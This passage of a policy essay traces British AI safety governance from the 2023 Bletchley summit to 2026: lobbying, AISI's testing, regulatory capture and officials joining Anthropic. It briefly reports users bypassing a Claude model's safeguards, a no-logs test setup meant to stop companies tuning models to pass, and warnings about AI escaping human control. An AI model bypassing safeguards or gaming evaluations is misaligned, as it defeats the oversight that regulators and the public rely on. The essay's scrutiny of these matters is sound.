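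The UK government replied that it had consulted widely beforehand. Its summary of that work, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), records 24 events, where participants raised bias, job losses and the risk of regulatory capture. Mian added that some civil society groups did attend. Both accounts can be true, but being consulted in October is less valuable than attending the summit in November.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, was more positive about the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called it "a very good idea" and thought the government had carried it out very well overall. Fear of extinction "dominated some of the Bletchley discussions, but by no means all". The industry was divided, and Meta had sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs,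 Nick Clegg, to argue for a much more optimistic view.

Martin's main worry was nevertheless close to the critics'. He argued that governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind daily theft and disruption. Exaggerating an existential threat from AI could waste effort in the same way. His warning carries some weight because he spent years on that kind of security work and supported the summit.

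Both assessments fit the more modest version of Clifford's evidence. The summit's agenda included present harms but was mostly about frontier risks. At least one of the summit's products was more balanced, the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chaired. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) notes that the report covers labour markets, privacy and the environment as well as misuse and loss of control, and also credits Britain with inventing the AI safety institute as a kind of public body.

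### Doubts among people who feared AI

Effective altruists seem to have written little in direct reply to Clarke. The easiest replies to find are to a different Politico article, "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed that article in October. The replies are evidence of how the movement responded to this kind of criticism, but not of what it thought of Sunak's Taskforce.

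Some people who replied online complained that reporters had ignored years of published argument about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Others accepted much of the criticism. One thought it reasonable to ask about Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies through investments, board seats and marriage. Another passed on a complaint that EA organisations avoided funding public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with the companies. If that complaint was accurate, it weakens the argument that people who sincerely fear AI would reliably oppose the industry.

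People who worried about AI were divided over the Taskforce from the start. When the government announced the £100 million in April 2023, Pieters (2023) judged in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* that the main aim was economic growth. Pieters did not know what the government meant by "safety" and thought the money was more likely to make AI more powerful. In June, after the accusation of "safety-washing" on LessWrong, a contributor named Hillebrandt agreed that the first announcement had read that way, but was encouraged by Hogarth's support for a pause and strict regulation.

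A united lobby that had designed the Taskforce would hardly have disagreed about it like this. A few well-placed people could still have had influence, since forum users may not have known what advisers were telling ministers. Hillebrandt also wanted more political action to push the unit towards safety, so some people on this side were trying to shape it. But they were doing so in public, and their reason was that they thought the government might still spend the money on something else.

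## What later evidence shows about influence, priorities and company interests

Most of the evidence about who spoke to Sunak in 2023 appeared after he left office, mainly from former officials and others who had been close to events. In it, the heads of AI companies play a much larger part than effective altruists do.

### Who moved Sunak

Ritchie and colleagues write that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. If so, the summit was partly the companies' idea. But they cite only one article, from 2024, for this, and TIME reports instead that Sunak raised the risks himself and invited the executives to a summit that Britain was already planning. A Lords committee had already proposed a London summit in 2018, though on the ethical use of AI.

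The warnings had probably reached Downing Street before that meeting, which makes it less important who first mentioned a summit there. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, describes Henry de Zoete, an aide who arrived in Downing Street in 2022 after working on the Vote Leave campaign and, in Silicon Valley, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. De Zoete told the cabinet secretary that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models. He then arranged the same briefing for the British government. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake, and at some point that year Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat.

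Geoffrey Hinton also met Alex Burghart, a minister, soon after ChatGPT's release. Hinton's most pressing concern was AI's power to persuade people. According to someone who was there, he pointed out that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence could get people to do.

Dunn names company heads, a famous scientist and a political aide from the Brexit campaign, but no effective altruist organisation. This supports the "Silicon Valley" half of Clarke's headline better than it supports the Citizens' emphasis on EA. An earlier profile in TIME does too. According to the profile, Matt Clifford helped design the Taskforce in spring 2023 and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms.

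There are some reasons for caution. People remember a prime minister hearing a deepfake much better than they remember an adviser's memo or hiring recommendation. The two groups also overlapped, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The companies did not all want the same thing, either. One former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then at Meta, had complained about the focus on safety: "You're putting people off AI."

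The briefings don't fully explain the change of policy either. If Dunn's dates are right, the government had heard some of these warnings by about the time of the March 2023 white paper, which still called specific action on foundation models premature. Sunak changed course only in late May and June, after Hinton's resignation and around the time of the extinction statement. He was also unusually receptive, having spent time in Silicon Valley. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised former ministers on new jobs, called him "the driving force behind the AI Safety Summit" in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

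Company heads and prominent scientists most likely persuaded a prime minister who was already interested. Effective altruists probably had more influence on what happened next, because they had funded many of the specialists the government later hired or consulted.

### Whether extreme risks crowded out present harms

The critics' most authoritative support came from the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Hogarth. In its report on large language models, published on 2 February 2024, the committee found that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. It also asked ministers to guard against regulatory capture.

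The peers wanted a shift in attention towards present harms, but they also thought Britain was neglecting the economic opportunities of AI. That puts them between the unions, which wanted more protection for workers, and ConservativeHome, which wanted Sunak to promote light regulation.

Four days later the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It addressed many of the issues the peers had raised, though it was not a reply to them. Ritchie and colleagues record that ministers expected every country would eventually want binding rules for highly capable general-purpose models. For the time being, ministers left existing regulators in charge and gave them more guidance and money, which provided some help to those dealing with present harms. They placed no new legal duties on the companies building frontier AI.

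Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the crowding-out argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

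This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, at least over the short time that a survey covers. It is much weaker evidence about ministers. People can worry about two risks at once, but governments have to divide a fixed number of summit sessions and officials between them. Most of the agenda at Bletchley did go to frontier risks.

The critics' case is weaker when judged by what the government did, which is the better test. The government had already decided against new AI legislation in its March 2023 white paper, before it became concerned about extinction, so fear of extinction can't be the main reason Britain had no law on automated hiring or biased algorithms. Sunak's government also continued to legislate on technology companies. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which became law in May 2024, affects companies in the AI sector,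 according to ACOBA.

After the July 2024 election, economic growth took up much more of ministers' attention. According to Dunn, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet in November 2024 as a solution to the government's problems. About a year earlier, he had briefed Rishi Sunak about AI as an existential threat. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called AI "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. The 2025 Spending Review allocated £2 billion of new funding to AI, compared with the £100 million that had launched the Taskforce.

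Labour had promised to do more than Sunak about the risks. In opposition, Kyle had mocked him as an "inaction man", and the party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech repeated the promise in softer terms, but no bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Kyle said that the government needed "a sense of humility" towards companies that were outspending the British state on innovation. This fits the critics' worry about company power well, and it has nothing to do with effective altruism. It also delayed the rules on frontier AI that many people worried about extinction wanted.

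### AISI from 2024 to 2026

AISI, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, relied on companies to grant access voluntarily, as the Taskforce had. After Sunak announced that the companies would open their models to the government, officials asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The companies refused. According to TIME, officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake, because they needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

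They agreed on a compromise in which AISI would test models on the companies' own computers and the companies would keep no logs, so that they could not watch the tests and adjust a model to pass. AISI would not enter classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, its testers could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

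By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three leading ones before their release. It and its American counterpart found that users could routinely bypass the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude. But AISI often did not publish its results or disclose whether a company had acted on them, and it had no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that it was hard to avoid depending on good relations with the companies "in a purely voluntary regime".

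The dispute over the weights is mixed evidence on regulatory capture. The government began by asking for the companies' most valuable property, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. But it quickly gave way, and the companies kept control over what AISI could see.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Meyer (2025) reported both under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, which was only half right. Ministers said the institute would not work on freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, which left its testing of dangerous capabilities in place. In July 2025 it launched a research coalition on safeguarding AI development, with Anthropic and Amazon among the members. The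 government changed the name to suit its interest in growth and security, but kept most of the agenda that had annoyed critics in 2023.

The institute was also still working on present harms before it was renamed. Opinio Juris lists the institute's research on manipulation and effects on society alongside its tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks.

By 2026 the decision by Sunak's government to found AISI looked wise. AISI was a source of expertise that did not depend entirely on what companies chose to announce. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body given access to assess the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week AISI had published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another think tank, called AISI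 the "anchor" of British influence over international AI governance.

Concern about extreme risks had spread well beyond the people the Citizens investigated. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a committee chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

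On 30 November AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a warning from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

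Burnham told MPs the same day that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wanted the G20 to agree on four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
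- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Two days earlier Burnham had spoken to Hassabis and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both of whom had met Sunak in May 2023. Unlike Sunak, he could also draw on three years of government testing. But AISI may not have given him a fully independent view, because its co-director, de Zoete, apparently arranged the companies' briefing for Sunak's government, and the institute has recruited from the companies it tests. People who distrusted the network in 2023 could therefore conclude that its influence had continued, while those who trusted it could conclude that its warning was well founded.

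These events make the peers' 2024 criticism look less well founded. Loss of control was one of the subjects that critics called remote when the summit took it up, although an AI that escapes human control is not necessarily an existential risk. The events don't show that the government handled present harms well or that Sunak chose his advisers well.

Britain had also not solved the problem of access. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a ministerial answer of 3 December, confirmed that AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment and described this in terms of its "strong relationships" with developers.

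Parliament had even less access. METR, the successor to the Taskforce's partner ARC Evals, had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White, refused on 4 December because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help competitors (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking to see the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Hogarth had warned in 2023 about companies marking their own homework. METR had now provided some outside scrutiny of Anthropic, but MPs could not read its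 full report.

### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In September 2025 ACOBA considered Sunak's application to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He said that the company had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition, that he would advise its senior managers on economic and geopolitical trends, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife.

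ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the role as a reward for Sunak's decisions in office. It reasoned that he had only one substantive meeting with Anthropic as prime minister, the May 2023 roundtable, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The government's agreements with Anthropic came after he left. The finding is useful but limited because it relied largely on information from Sunak and the Cabinet Office. ACOBA also acknowledged that he had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic".

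It therefore set conditions. For two years from his last day in office, Sunak could not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts to help it
- advise it on bids or contracts connected with the government
- advise it on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister
- start any contact with the government on its behalf

The two years ran from July 2024, so these restrictions expired in July 2026, about ten months after the committee gave its advice. A separate ban on using privileged information had no end date, and as an MP he was still subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

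In November 2025 Sunak told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were already working well with security researchers in London. *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025) presents this as a considerable softening of his view. He may well have become less worried about the technology, but his position on regulation had changed little since shortly before the Bletchley summit, when he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His opposition to early rules therefore can't be a product of his later work as an adviser, though it may have made him more attractive as one.

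### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's case is more awkward for the government because he tried to hold both a public post and a job at Anthropic. He had chaired the research agency ARIA since it was founded in 2022. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit the company.

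Anthropic announced Clifford's appointment on 2 September. According to The Next Web, he was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America, and ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic. He would therefore have chaired a public body that was a customer of his employer. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

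Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes his statement that he did not want his new role to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. On 7 September, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked for the government's conflict assessments and complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

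The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in a reply on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald defended the arrangements but asked officials to consider stronger processes for managing conflicts. In the letter, McDonald summarised the safeguards but did not publish the assessment that had led officials to approve both jobs.

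Neither case proves anything about 2023. Clifford joined Anthropic almost three years after his summit role ended, and The Next Web found no allegation or evidence that he had acted improperly. A company that deals with governments has an obvious reason to hire someone who understands them, whether or not that person ever did the company a favour.

The moves raise a problem even if there was no secret bargain. Officials who can see that AI companies hire people who have run AI policy have some reason to avoid antagonising those companies, even if nobody has offered them a job. Rules that apply only once a minister or adviser accepts a post come too late. Promptly publishing conflicts of interest while people are still in government would help more.
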